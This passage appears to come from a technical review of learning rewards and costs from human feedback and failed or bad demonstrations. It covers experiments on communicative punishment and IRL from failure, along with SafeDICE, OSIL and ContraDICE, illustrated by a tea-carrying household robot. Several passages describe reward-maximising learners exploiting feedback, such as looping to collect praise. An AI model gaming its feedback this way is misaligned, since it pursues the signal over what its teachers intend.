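That comparison is a little loose, because the two groups saw different points. A second experiment with 84 people separated how the examples were chosen from how learners believed they were chosen. Each person saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. People who thought a teacher had selected the three lines generalised less broadly than people who thought the lines were a random sample, regardless of how the lines were actually chosen. The lines were all positive examples, but the result supports the idea that the same evidence means something different when somebody chose it on purpose. The teachers in the rectangle game also had an easier job than most parents, because they could see exactly where the boundary was.

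### What people mean by punishment

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people use a punishment, such as a scolding, as a number to add to the reward function. They asked 39 online participants to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. After each step, a participant responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats.

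The participants were commenting on whether each step was right or wrong, and the dog was supposed to work out the whole task from the comments. If they had meant their feedback as something for the dog to maximise, they would have avoided rewarding it for walking in circles, but 36 of the 39 gave feedback that a reward-seeking dog could exploit. On average, one six-step loop through the garden and back to the start earned 1.2 points, on a scale where the treats were worth 1. With another 80 people, it made no detectable difference whether the scale used physical responses such as shocks and treats or only scolding and praise.

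Ho and colleagues then ran three studies, each with 180 people, in which the virtual pupil actually learned from the feedback. Some pupils were programmed to maximise reward. Others calculated how probable the teacher's rewards and punishments would be for each behaviour the teacher might want. People were more successful at teaching the whole task to the second kind of pupil. When a reward-maximising pupil walked back and forth to collect more praise, people did not reduce their praise any more than they did for the other kind. The pattern also held when the pupil was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog.

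Some evidence supports the other side. When a dog had performed perfectly for seven days in a row, people's praise faded enough that the six-step loop no longer earned significantly more than zero. But they still praised the intermediate steps, which someone designing incentives would have little reason to do.

*Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports four further experiments that support the same conclusion. People expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and expected learning to depend on how easily the learner could infer the message. A robot that treats scolding only as a negative reward could therefore miss what the scolding is meant to communicate. If people praise it for each metre it moves away from the bed and scold it only mildly for approaching, it might approach again to earn more praise for moving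 away.

The first experiment is also relevant to choosing between the threshold and comparison models. Fifteen of the 39 participants punished steps that were not the best available, including steps along the path in the wrong direction. Another 16 punished steps into the garden and rewarded steps onto the path in any direction. The first group was comparing each step with the right one, while the second was judging whether the step was permissible. Both groups had the same instructions and scale, so a learner that applies one model to everybody will misinterpret many of its teachers.

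Even a single person's standard for judging an action changes with the learner's past behavior. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told participants that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at reaching a goal without crossing some green squares. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, average feedback on the first step of that round was 9.8 for the dog that had been bad, −18.3 for the one that had been alright and −10.8 for the one that had been good.

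MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback tracks what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

advantage = expected reward after this action − expected reward of the learner's usual behaviour in the same situation

This is close to a comparison model in which the alternative is whatever the learner normally does. It explains why feedback often tapers off during training, since a habitual action has an advantage near zero. If the robot spills a little on every trip, the family may eventually stop scolding it, and the robot shouldn't conclude that they now like spills.

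The results don't fit the formula perfectly. The "alright" dog was repeating its earlier behavior, so the advantage of its first step should have been about zero. Yet it received the harshest feedback of the three dogs, though not significantly harsher than the "good" dog's. The experiment shows that a learner's record influences the feedback it gets, but people probably consider other things too. These participants may also have compared the step with the shortest route.

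### When the learner misjudges the person

People sometimes teach and sometimes just react, and a robot may have to guess which they are doing. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a robot that assumes people are teaching with a literal robot, which assumes they simply act on their preferences. They prove that taking a teacher literally is never worse than mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher, provided that the attempt to teach isn't counterproductive. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a person who isn't teaching, so a robot that assumes teaching can't do better with that person. And a person who tries to teach a literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't try.

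Suppose the lodger walked past the child at 3 metres and a parent complained. Nobody chose that distance to mark the limit, which could well be 5 metres. A robot that assumes the example was chosen to teach will lean towards a limit near 3 metres and may pass at 4, while one that looks only at the label will stay unsure of the limit and sometimes keep further away than it needs to.

Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who moved through grids in which coloured tiles could be safe or carry a penalty. Some people were only earning points, and others knew that a learner would see their route. The literal robot identified the penalty colours at least as accurately as the robot that assumed teaching, even with people who were trying to teach. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. These were demonstrations of good behaviour, so the data are only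 indirect evidence about condemned actions, although the proof covers any task in which the person and robot share a goal.

A robot makes a worse kind of error when it is wrong about the options the person had in mind. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping distracts them from a bigger, cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they prefer flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

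Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids containing lava. A simulated person chose the best path from one menu, while the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. When the robot's menu included all of the person's options plus a better one, the robot's performance fell by an average of 0.228 points compared with a robot given the true menu. When each menu contained paths missing from the other, and only the robot's contained the best path, the average loss was 2.059 points. The median loss was zero in both cases, so the high average came from a few large losses, the largest being 24.7 points. These can happen when the person picks the less bad of two bad paths and every other path on the robot's menu is better. The person then appears to have chosen the worst available path, so the robot infers that they like lava.

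A misunderstood scolding can have the same effect. Suppose the robot takes a detour round the bed with the tea, and the parent scolds it because they expected it to wait in the kitchen until the child woke up. The robot assumes that the only alternative was the short route past the bed. It starts out giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that the short route is seven points worse than the detour and that it is four points better. With β at 1, a parent who was comparing the two routes would condemn the detour about once in 1,100 trips under the first hypothesis and 98 times in 100 under the second. After a single scolding, the robot therefore believes, at odds of more than 1,000 to 1, that it should drive past the sleeping child.

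Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a larger set of options, which makes the disastrous combination less likely. If the robot had thought it equally likely that the parent wanted it to wait, and waiting was three points better than the detour under both hypotheses, the same scolding would have produced odds of only about two to one. Those odds would still favor the wrong hypothesis, but a few ordinary trips by the parent could correct them. In the simulations, however, larger sets tended to leave the robot less certain than it should have been when the person's set already contained the best path. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot check with the person when feedback looks implausible given the options it has assumed. The tea robot, for example, could ask the parent what it should have done instead.

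## How is a reward or cost function learned from bad demonstrations?

Methods for learning from bad demonstrations differ in what they assume about how the demonstrations went wrong. The oldest methods assume that the demonstrations were close to good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning from failure drops that assumption but needs successful demonstrations to compare with the failures. Several recent methods need only a few demonstrations labelled as bad and many unlabelled ones.

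### Searching around a failed attempt

Suppose the living-room door has a raised sill, and nobody in the family can get the robot over it with a full cup of tea. On one attempt the robot stalls, and on another it hits the sill too hard and spills the tea, so it has no successful trip to copy. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) looked for ways to learn from such attempts while deliberately avoiding the person's mistakes.

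Grollman and Billard (2012) argue in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* that a robot shouldn't repeat a failed motion exactly, but that similar motions are worth trying because the person was trying to succeed. The differences between the person's attempts suggest how widely the robot should search.

Their program fits bell-shaped curves to the speeds the person used in each position. Ordinary imitation would pick the average speed, in the middle of the curve. Grollman and Billard replace each curve with one that has a hole in the middle:

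donut = 2 × (wide bell curve) − 1 × (narrow bell curve with the same centre)

When a single joint is moving and the hole is fully open, the narrow curve is half as wide as the wide one. The two curves cancel exactly at the centre, and the most likely speeds are about one standard deviation of the wide curve to either side. The program closes the hole where the attempts agree closely, so the robot more or less copies the person, and opens it where they differ, so the robot explores. After each failed try, the program adds the robot's new motion to its data.

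In one test a robot arm had to flip a foam block onto its end without toppling it, and in another it had to launch a ball from a catapult into a basket. Each time, it started from two failed human attempts and kept trying until it succeeded, without a score to show whether it was getting closer. It needed an average of 4.2 tries for the block and 6.7 for the basket. When Grollman and Billard added a score, the donut method took 4.3 and 7.7 tries, while PoWER, an existing technique for improving robot movements, took 4.6 and 11.0. The people had needed 5.2 and 3.5. The samples were small, with only three sets of demonstrations for the basket.

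Both tasks involved a single joint. For harder problems, such as choosing the ball's position, speed and angle in simulated mini-golf, Grollman and Billard used one broad curve with a hole at every failed attempt. The best method overall had no holes and searched around the person's last attempt. In a test with only one correct setting, this method used one person's seven failures and succeeded after an average of 335 tries, compared with 6,547 for a search with holes. With another person's 29 failures, the search with holes took 59 tries and the search around the last attempt took 198, but a search around all the failures, without holes, took only 60. The direction in which people were improving was generally more useful than the exact points they had ruled out.

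The hole can also be in the wrong place. If a single curve covers both the push that stalled and the push that spilled the tea, its centre lies between them, where the right push may be.

Hertel and Ahmadzadeh (2021), in *Learning from Successful and Failed Demonstrations via Optimization*, object that failures aren't always close attempts. A parent who steers the robot straight at the bed to show it what is forbidden isn't narrowly missing anything. Hertel and Ahmadzadeh therefore ask the teacher to sort the recordings into successes and failures. Their program works out an average path for each group and how much the recordings vary around it at each moment. It then looks for a path with the lowest value of

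(squared distance from the successes) − (squared distance from the failures),

measuring each distance relative to that variation. The program can work from a single recording of either kind. Like the donut method, however, it produces a movement and no reward function, so the robot learns where not to go without learning what was wrong with going there.

### Matching the successes and moving away from the failures

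Inverse reinforcement learning from failure (IRLF), a method by Shiarlis and colleagues, produces a reward function. It builds on maximum-entropy IRL, which finds the most random policy whose feature expectations match those of the successful demonstrations. IRLF keeps that requirement and adds a bonus for differing from the failed ones.

For each feature k, let zₖ be the policy's feature expectation minus the average in the failures, with the policy starting from the same situations as the failures did. The learner solves this problem:

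maximise: randomness of the policy + Σ θₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σ θₖ²

subject to: the policy's feature expectations = the successes' feature expectations

The number θₖ sets how much the difference in feature k counts, and the learner chooses it along with the policy. The last term keeps these numbers from growing without limit, and an engineer chooses λ, which controls how strongly it does so. For a given zₖ, the best θₖ is the one at which the slope of the expression, zₖ − λθₖ, is zero. So θₖ = zₖ/λ. Shiarlis and colleagues show that this is also the weight that the failures contribute to feature k in the reward function:

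failure weight = (policy's feature expectation − failures' feature expectation) ÷ λ

Each feature's total weight is its failure weight plus a success weight. The learner adjusts the success weights in small steps, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. After each step, it recalculates the failure weights, plans a new policy with the new reward function, and repeats.

Suppose the feature is the number of collisions. The current policy averages 1 per trip, the failures average 5, and λ is 2. The failure weight is then (1 − 5) ÷ 2 = −2, so each collision reduces the reward by 2. The next policy will avoid collisions more, and if it averages only 0.2 per trip, the weight becomes −2.4. The weight can't fall below −2.5, because no policy can have fewer than zero collisions.

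That limit depends on λ and on how many collisions the parent staged, neither of which measures how bad a collision is. If the parent had staged ten collisions per trip, the limit would be −5, and the robot would treat each collision as up to twice as bad.

Substituting θₖ = zₖ/λ into the problem gives a bonus of zₖ²/(2λ) for each feature. Because the difference is squared, IRLF rewards a difference in either direction. A policy with 6 collisions per trip would get a failure weight of +0.5, which rewards collisions. If the parent drove slowly while staging the violations, the failure weights would also favour speed. The successful demonstrations have to counteract these effects.

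### Why partly good failures don't cancel the successes

If nine in ten failed trips still bring the tea to the sofa, one might expect the failures to push the robot away from the sofa just as the successes pull it there. The table tracks two features during training, with λ fixed at 2.

| Feature, per trip | Successes | Failures | Policy early on | Failure weight | Policy later | Failure weight |
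|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the sofa | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.35 | 1.0 | +0.05 |
| Collisions | 0 | 5 | 1 | −2.00 | 0.1 | −2.45 |

The failure weight depends on how much the failures differ from the current policy. As the robot learns from the successes to reach the sofa, it becomes more like the failures, which also reach it, so the difference shrinks and the weight almost vanishes. The difference in collisions grows, and so does the weight on them. The policy must also match the successes, whereas differing from the failures is only a bonus. If a failure weight still pushes the robot away from the sofa, the learner keeps raising the success weight to compensate.

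λ should start large because failures can mislead the learner early in training. An untrained policy seldom reaches the sofa, so the failures seem to differ from it by reaching the sofa too often, and the resulting weight of −0.35 discourages the robot from delivering the tea. With λ at 100, that weight would be only −0.007. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a λ so large that the failures hardly count, then shrink it by a fixed factor at each step until it reaches a chosen minimum. They also do this because the success weights change gradually while the failure weights can jump, which may make the policy swing back and forth. In their three simulated navigation tests, a shrinking λ always made learning steadier, though slower in two. The final value sets how much bad examples count against good ones, and choosing it is a separate problem.

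### What the tests of IRLF showed

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested IRLF on a small grid in which a robot has to reach a target while an obstacle moves. They wrote two reward functions, one to generate successes and the other to generate failures, and scored each learned policy on both. A good learner should score high on the success reward and low on the failure reward.

In the contrasting test, the robot reached the target and avoided the obstacle in the successful demonstrations, and sought out the obstacle in the failed ones. In the overlapping test, the robot sought out both the obstacle and the target in the failed demonstrations, so they were partly right. In the complementary test, the successful demonstrations showed only that the robot should reach the target, and the failed ones showed only collisions. IRLF earned more of the success reward than ordinary IRL in all three tests.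 It did better on the failure reward only in the complementary test, where the successful demonstrations gave no information about the obstacle. In the overlapping test, IRLF prioritized reaching the target, even though this also earned failure reward.

In the contrasting test, Shiarlis and colleagues raised the number of starting positions for successes from 5 to 2,000 and left the failures at 5. Inverse reinforcement learning from failure (IRLF) still scored higher on the success reward than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL had learned a reward function that was flat around the obstacle, while the one IRLF learned dropped there. A robot that starts somewhere new needs that drop to avoid the obstacle, because the recorded routes no longer guide it around.

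Another experiment used a simulated factory with 512 states, in which an agent shapes, cleans, paints and joins two parts. The failed demonstrations came from a reward function that valued a clean part ten times as much as the true reward function did but penalised joining the parts. IRLF did better than ordinary IRL on both scores and came close to the value of the policy that generated the successful demonstrations.

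The last test started from real recordings of 47 trips in which an expert drove a telepresence robot towards a person, politely avoiding someone else who was standing or moving nearby. The 59 failed demonstrations were the rude trips staged in a simulator. Nobody knew the true reward function behind either set, so Shiarlis and colleagues used ordinary IRL to learn a reward function from each set and treated the two results as the true ones. They then generated new demonstrations from these reward functions and tested IRLF on them.

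The "true" rewards in the robot test were therefore learned too. IRLF clearly beat ordinary IRL at recovering the reward fitted to the polite trips, which shows that it can handle a large, realistic problem. This doesn't show that the robot came closer to what people consider polite, because any mistake in the first round of fitting became part of the reward used to judge the methods. All the methods scored about the same on the failure reward, and Shiarlis and colleagues conclude that imitating good behaviour was enough to avoid the bad behaviour in this case.

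In all five tests, IRLF was better than ordinary IRL at recovering the goal behind the successful demonstrations, but it improved the failure score only in the complementary and factory tests. In the other three, learning from failures helped the robot do the task better without making it less likely to do what the failures showed.

### Failures that are right until the last moment

Xie, Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from honest failures. People used virtual-reality controllers to make a simulated robot pick up blocks and mugs. Failed grasps looked much like successful ones until the last few steps, when the fingers ended up slightly out of place. Xie and colleagues therefore give the failures credit for being mostly right. Their likelihood model is

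P(recordings) ∝ exp(α × value of all the recorded actions + β × (policy's similarity to the successes − policy's similarity to the failures))

The value of an action is the reward the robot can expect after taking it. The first part includes the failures, so it favours reward functions under which even the failed trips consist mostly of good actions. The second part favours reward functions whose best policy resembles the successes more than the failures.

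To measure similarity, the program compares each recorded action with the alternatives. Each claim that one action is better than another restricts the reward weights to one side of a plane, and the program represents the claim as an arrow perpendicular to that plane. It computes one set of arrows for what the person did and another for what the current policy would do in the same situations. It then pairs the closest arrows and averages how well they align.

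Early in training, the difference between the two similarities fluctuates around zero and can mislead the learner. A second version therefore adds a term for the absolute size of the difference. At first this term has a larger coefficient and favours any reward function that separates the two groups, even one that gets them the wrong way round. By the end of training it has the same coefficient as the original term, so if the learner has mistakenly fitted the failures, the two terms cancel and leave ordinary Bayesian IRL, which treats every recording as an attempt to earn reward.

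Each kind of object had 120 demonstrations, including 33 failures for the blocks and 44 for the mugs. When the learner had two successes for every failure, its error was 0.78 per cent on blocks and 3.12 per cent on mugs. Maximum-entropy IRL, given only the successes, had errors of 3.99 and 5.77 per cent, and ordinary Bayesian IRL did even worse. The second version was better than the first in five of Xie and colleagues' six comparisons.

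They measured performance with a "true reward" of 0.02 for positions within the region where successful grasps ended, 0.01 for positions within the region that the rest of those grasps covered, and −0.01 everywhere else. This reward favours anything that resembles the successful recordings. The improvement therefore means that the failures helped the robot imitate successful grasps more closely, but the reward did not include anyone's judgement of a bad grasp.

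### Subtracting time spent in bad places

*Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) describes a task by how much time the robot should spend in each state, rather than by a reward function. The method averages the time that positive demonstrations spend in each state and subtracts the time that negative ones spend there. A controller then moves the robot so that the way it divides its time among states roughly matches the result. If there are only negative demonstrations, the method subtracts their time from an even spread over all the states.

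In the main test, 24 beginners tried to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it balanced. Kalinowska and colleagues used each person's best attempts as positive demonstrations and some of their early failures as negative ones. A controller that learned from the positive demonstrations alone balanced the pole about as well as the people had, or a little better. One that learned from three of each did significantly better than both the people and the positive-only controller. In one example, a controller that learned from only three negative demonstrations took about 20 seconds to get the pole upright.

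The balancing test does not show how much of the gain came from extra data. For the one participant whose results Kalinowska and colleagues report in detail, the positive-only version used three recordings and the combined version used six.

A second test, in which a simulated arm had to wipe a table around an object, is a fairer comparison because both versions learned from five recordings. The positive-only version used five positive recordings, and the combined version used three positive and two negative ones. The positive-only arm sometimes hit the object. An arm that learned from the two negative recordings alone seldom hit it but left much of the table dirty. The combined version never hit it, and in its median run it wiped the whole table. Replacing two good examples with two bad ones improved the results here, perhaps because the task involved both covering an area and avoiding part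 of it.

Because this method measures everything in time, a negative demonstration subtracts more from a place the longer it stays there, so it might circle an obstacle repeatedly. A parent who parks the robot beside the bed for a minute would mark that spot strongly, but a half-second spill would barely register. The kitchen would also lose some value, only because every trip, including the bad ones, starts there.

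### Finding the harmful moment

People often judge a trip as a whole. A family might mark 50 trips as fine and 50 as bad without saying what happened at each step. The learner then has to work out which steps made the bad trips bad, which is known as a credit assignment problem.

The simplest solution is to give every step the same label as its trip. Most steps in a bad trip will be mislabeled, but the errors tend to average out. If all 100 trips pass through the hall, half of the hall's labels are bad. If 40 bad trips and 2 good ones pass the bed, 95 per cent of the labels there are bad, so the bed stands out. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) takes this approach, treating the labels on whole trajectories as noisy labels for single states and training a classifier on them. In several simulated tasks, including driving, robots that used the learned costs did almost as well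 as robots that knew the true ones.

*TraCeS* (2025) also uses the order of events. It assumes that a trip stays unacceptable once a violation has occurred. The program estimates the chance of getting through each step without a violation, then multiplies these chances to predict the verdict. If the four stages of a trip have chances of 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.99, the probability that the trip is still acceptable drops from 97 to about 10 per cent at the third stage. The program therefore attributes the violation almost entirely to that stage. The assumption is more reasonable for scalding a child than for delivering the tea late, because a family might forgive a late delivery if the tea arrived hot.

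Here too, only acceptable trips can show which steps are harmless. If the parent uses a red cup in every staged violation and nobody uses it at other times, the robot will learn to treat the cup as part of the violation.

### Learning a cost from a few bad trips

A family may not want the robot to practise near the child while it learns what they object to. Offline methods avoid this by learning from a fixed set of recordings. Three of them assume that the family has marked a few trips as bad and left many more unlabelled. The marked trips, like the lodger's fast deliveries past the bed, do the job well but break some rule.

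These methods separate doing the job from staying safe. The robot should find a policy that has

the highest expected reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ b,

where the cost function scores violations and b is the limit. Neither the reward nor the cost appears in the recordings, so a learner has to find substitutes for both.

Jang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, estimate what the unlabelled recordings would look like without the bad behaviour. If a share p of the unlabelled behaviour is bad, then for each pair of situation and action

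share in good trips = (share in unlabelled trips − p × share in bad trips) ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose half the unlabelled behaviour is bad. The hall takes up 10 per cent of the steps in both the unlabelled and the bad sets, so its share in good trips is (10 − 5) ÷ 0.5, or 10 per cent, and the robot goes on using it. The spot beside the bed takes up 4 per cent of the unlabelled steps and 8 per cent of the bad ones, so its share in good trips is (4 − 4) ÷ 0.5, or zero. In practice, the program trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and derives the shares from the classifier. It then clones the unlabelled behaviour, weighting each step according to how typical that step and the ones after it are of good trips.

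The subtraction works only for harms that the labelled trips include. Suppose people run over the cat's tail in 2 per cent of the steps in the unlabelled trips, but never in the labelled ones. The formula gives (2 − 0) ÷ 0.5, or 4 per cent, so the robot would run over the tail twice as often as the people did. *DexDICE* (2026) reports that SafeDICE broke the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks, and attributes this to bad examples that did not adequately cover the unsafe behaviour. Methods with access to the true costs and rewards broke the limit on 3 to 8 of the tasks.

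In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) learn an explicit cost function through multiple instance learning, a technique for data whose labels apply to groups. In the usual version, a group, or "bag", counts as positive if at least one of its members is positive. Each bag in SafeMIL contains many trips, rather than the steps of a single trip. Some bags hold only trips marked as bad, and the rest hold only unlabelled trips.

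If one unlabelled trip in ten is good, a bag of eight drawn at random has a 57 per cent chance of containing at least one good trip, and a bag of 128 is almost certain to. The bad bag should therefore have the higher average cost, provided that all bad trips have about the same cost. The program adjusts the cost function until it scores the bad bags higher. Since the function scores each step separately, the cost of steps that are common in both kinds of bag rises little, while steps that are more common in the bad bags get a high cost. The robot then clones the unlabelled trips, giving less weight to those with a higher total cost.

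Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks with 50 bad and 200 unlabelled trajectories. Three tasks involved moving fast within a speed limit, and three involved navigating around hazards. They measured how far each policy's cost exceeded that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. SafeMIL had the lowest cost of the methods compared on the three speed tasks and one navigation task. It did worse than the best alternative on the other two navigation tasks. On one of these, its excess cost was 39.2, compared with 4.8 for a method that learns from comparisons.

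They report a median performance 3.7 times better than the best alternative. Ratios like this grow very large when a policy comes close to the reference. On one speed task, for example, the excess costs were 0.86 and 25.7, a ratio of about 30. Large bags made the robot safer in a swimming task, but bags of one or eight did slightly better in a navigation task.

### OSIL: comparing trips in pairs

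SafeDICE and SafeMIL treat the unlabelled trips as a mixture of good and bad ones, but real trips range from harmless through slightly careless to dangerous. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows unlabelled trips to have any level of cost and assumes only that their average cost is lower than that of the trips marked as bad.

The cost function c gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and a trip's total cost C is the sum of these numbers, with later steps counting slightly less. The program repeatedly draws one bad trip and one unlabelled trip and calculates

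P(the bad trip costs more) = exp(C(bad)) ÷ (exp(C(bad)) + exp(C(unlabelled)))

loss = −log P(the bad trip costs more)

If the bad trip has a total cost of 3 and the other has 1, the probability is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If both cost 2, the probability is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. To reduce the loss, the program raises the cost of steps typical of bad trips and lowers the cost of steps typical of the rest. In a minority of comparisons, the unlabelled trip is the worse of the two, which pushes the costs the wrong way.

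In practice the program compares stretches of five steps. A second loss makes it represent steps from the same stretch similarly. Removing this loss made the learned policies less safe on average. A drawback of the loss may be that it gives neighbouring steps similar costs, so the program finds a dangerous stretch of the trip more reliably than the exact moment of harm.

Next, the robot needs a policy. Because the unlabelled trips all do the job well, Burnwal and colleagues use closeness to them as a substitute for reward. They prove that a policy's reward can fall below that of the recorded behaviour only by an amount that depends on how far the two policies differ. The problem becomes

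minimise: −average of log π(recorded action)

subject to: expected total cost of π ≤ b

where π(recorded action) is the probability that the policy gives to what the person did. The first line is ordinary behaviour cloning. To solve the problem, they replace the limit with a penalty:

loss = −average of log π(recorded action) + κ × expected total cost of π

The weight κ rises when the policy's first actions lead to higher expected costs than the recorded actions, and falls when they lead to lower ones. If the policy's expected cost is one point higher throughout, κ is about 2.7 times as large as when the two are equal. This version drops the limit b, so a family can't directly tell the robot how much risk they will accept. The robot instead tries to be safer than the people in the recordings.

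On the same six tasks, the method's average excess cost was about 2.8 times lower than the best alternative's, with similar task success. Plain cloning did the tasks well but was unsafe. SafeDICE was about as unsafe as plain cloning on most tasks, which Burnwal and colleagues attribute to its assumption that every trip is either good or bad. The comparison didn't include SafeMIL, so it doesn't show which of the two methods is better.

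How safely OSIL behaves depends on how many bad trajectories it learns from and what makes them bad. On one navigation task, its safety declined steadily as the number of bad trajectories fell from 50 to 5, although it still outperformed the alternatives. It also outperformed them when a fifth of the trajectories labeled bad were actually ordinary. But when Burnwal and colleagues added trajectories that performed the task itself poorly, none of the methods learned to be safe. A robot can fail to deliver tea by standing still, going in circles or driving off in any wrong direction, and a few dozen examples can't cover all of these and the dangerous trips too. Labeling both clumsy and dangerous trajectories "bad" may therefore keep the robot from learning what is dangerous.

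OSIL learns a cost that estimates how likely a step is to belong to a bad trajectory. In tests, this cost followed the true cost well on three tasks and partly on the other three. However, Burnwal and colleagues had drawn the bad examples from the costliest 30 per cent of trajectories, so resembling a bad example was already linked to having a high true cost.

A family's bad trips may be less uniform. Suppose that on 49 of 50 bad trips the robot passes close to the child and nothing happens, and on the other it tips hot tea over the child. Steps beside the bed appear often in bad trips, so OSIL learns to give them a high cost. The scalding appears only once, so it has little influence on the loss. Even if OSIL gave the scalding step the maximum cost of 1, ten uneventful steps beside the bed could together cost almost 10. To rank these correctly, the robot would need information about how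 bad each outcome is and how likely it is, which the label "bad" does not provide.

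## How much should bad examples count against good ones?

Inverse reinforcement learning from failure uses a shrinking λ to control how strongly bad examples count, and Burnwal and colleagues use an adjustable safety weight, but neither method shows what the balance should be. Giving good and bad examples equal weight isn't neutral either, because they guide a learner in different ways.

A robot that copies a good example has a definite target. If the parent goes round the bed on six trips in ten, the robot can aim for that proportion and check whether it has reached it. Almost any behaviour satisfies an instruction to differ from a bad example. A robot that only has to differ from the lodger, who hurries past the bed, could go round, but it could also park in the kitchen or pour the tea into the fish tank. If its score rises the more its behaviour differs from the lodger's, the strangest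 behaviour will score highest.

### Attraction minus repulsion

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, put both instructions into one formula. Their method, ContraDICE, looks for the policy whose visitation distribution gives the lowest value of

(divergence from good behaviour) − α × (divergence from bad behaviour).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(learner's probability ÷ demonstrator's probability) over what the learner does. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The number α sets how much the bad examples count.

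Subtracting a divergence can produce an objective with many low points, and a learner may get stuck in a poor one. Hoang and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen when α is at most 1, because the objective is then convex, meaning that any low point is also the lowest. Both divergences contain the same convex term, with weights of 1 and −α, so its combined weight is 1 − α, which isn't negative. The remaining terms are linear. The proof is specific to this divergence, and with other common measures the objective can lose convexity even when α is small.

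When there is only one situation to consider, the best policy has a simple form:

probability of an action ∝ (good probability ÷ bad probability^α)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose the robot is at the living-room door and can go round the bed, through the middle of the room, or past the bed. Good demonstrators choose these with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and bad ones with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With α at 0.5, the exponent is 2, so each action's weight is the square of its probability among good demonstrators, divided by its probability among bad ones. The weights are 3.6, 0.3 and 0.017, which normalize to a policy of about 0.92, 0.08 and 0.004. The robot goes round the bed more consistently than the good demonstrators do, and almost never goes past it.

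Adding a fourth route, through the garden, barely changes the other probabilities. Good demonstrators take it once in 1,000 trips and bad ones once in 100,000.

| α | Round the bed | Middle | Past the bed | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 89.6% | 7.5% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 45.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 54.0% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

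At 0.9 the exponent is 10, and the garden outweighs the route round the bed by about 165 million to one. Good demonstrators hardly ever go through the garden, but bad ones do so even less, and the formula magnifies the difference. The robot now takes a route that almost nobody showed it, which is a problem even though the garden may be perfectly safe.

The result also depends on a probability that nobody could measure, because ten bad trips contain only ten choices at the door, far too few to distinguish one in 100,000 from one in 10,000. If the learner's estimate were one in 10,000, the robot would go round the bed about 86 per cent of the time, even with α at 0.9.

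Hoang and colleagues rewrite their objective in an equivalent form that helps to explain this behaviour. It keeps the robot close to the good and unlabelled recordings combined, with a weight of 1 − α, and adds a bonus for steps that are more typical of good behaviour than of bad. Raising α therefore also weakens the pressure to stay close to anything people have done. When α is 1, that pressure is gone, and in a single situation the robot always takes the action with the highest ratio of good to bad. Here it goes through the garden, where the ratio is 100 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 for going round.

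In practice, the program trains classifiers to estimate the ratios, learns the long-run value of each step, and imitates the recorded steps, giving more weight to the valuable ones. The exponent made training unstable, so Hoang and colleagues replaced part of the formula with a straight-line approximation. They also tried keeping the original formula and capping its extreme values. This stopped training from breaking down, but performance fell and the program failed to learn some tasks.

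### What ContraDICE gained from bad examples

Hoang and colleagues built 18 datasets from nine simulated tasks: four involving walking or running, four involving a robot hand, and one set in a kitchen. Each dataset had one expert trajectory, 10 or 25 bad ones, and a large unlabelled set that contained some expert behaviour. On their scale, random movement scores 0 and an expert scores around 100.

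| Method | Examples used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ContraDICE | Good, bad, unlabelled | 94.1 |
| ContraDICE without bad examples | Good, unlabelled | 78.8 |
| Best earlier method without bad examples | Good, unlabelled | 56.6 |
| Plain cloning | Unlabelled | 26.4 |
| SafeDICE | Bad, unlabelled | 19.5 |
| Naive adaptation of an older method | Good, bad, unlabelled | 9.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which differ only in whether bad examples were used. Including them raised the score by about 15 points on average, but unevenly. In one robot-hand task the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1, while in another it rose from 104.7 to 105.0, because the version without bad examples was already as good as the expert. SafeDICE, which subtracts the bad behaviour from the unlabelled behaviour, was not trained on the expert trajectory, so its low score is weak evidence of how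 well it uses bad examples. The naive adaptation had all three kinds of data and still did worse than plain cloning, so bad examples can evidently do more harm than good when a method handles them poorly.

ContraDICE could reach its best performance with one good trajectory and ten bad ones. Without bad ones, it needed three to five good trajectories. Hoang and colleagues estimate from this that two to five bad trajectories were worth about one good one. With plenty of good trajectories, however, a method that discards recordings unconnected to good behaviour could beat the version of ContraDICE without bad examples on the walking and running tasks.

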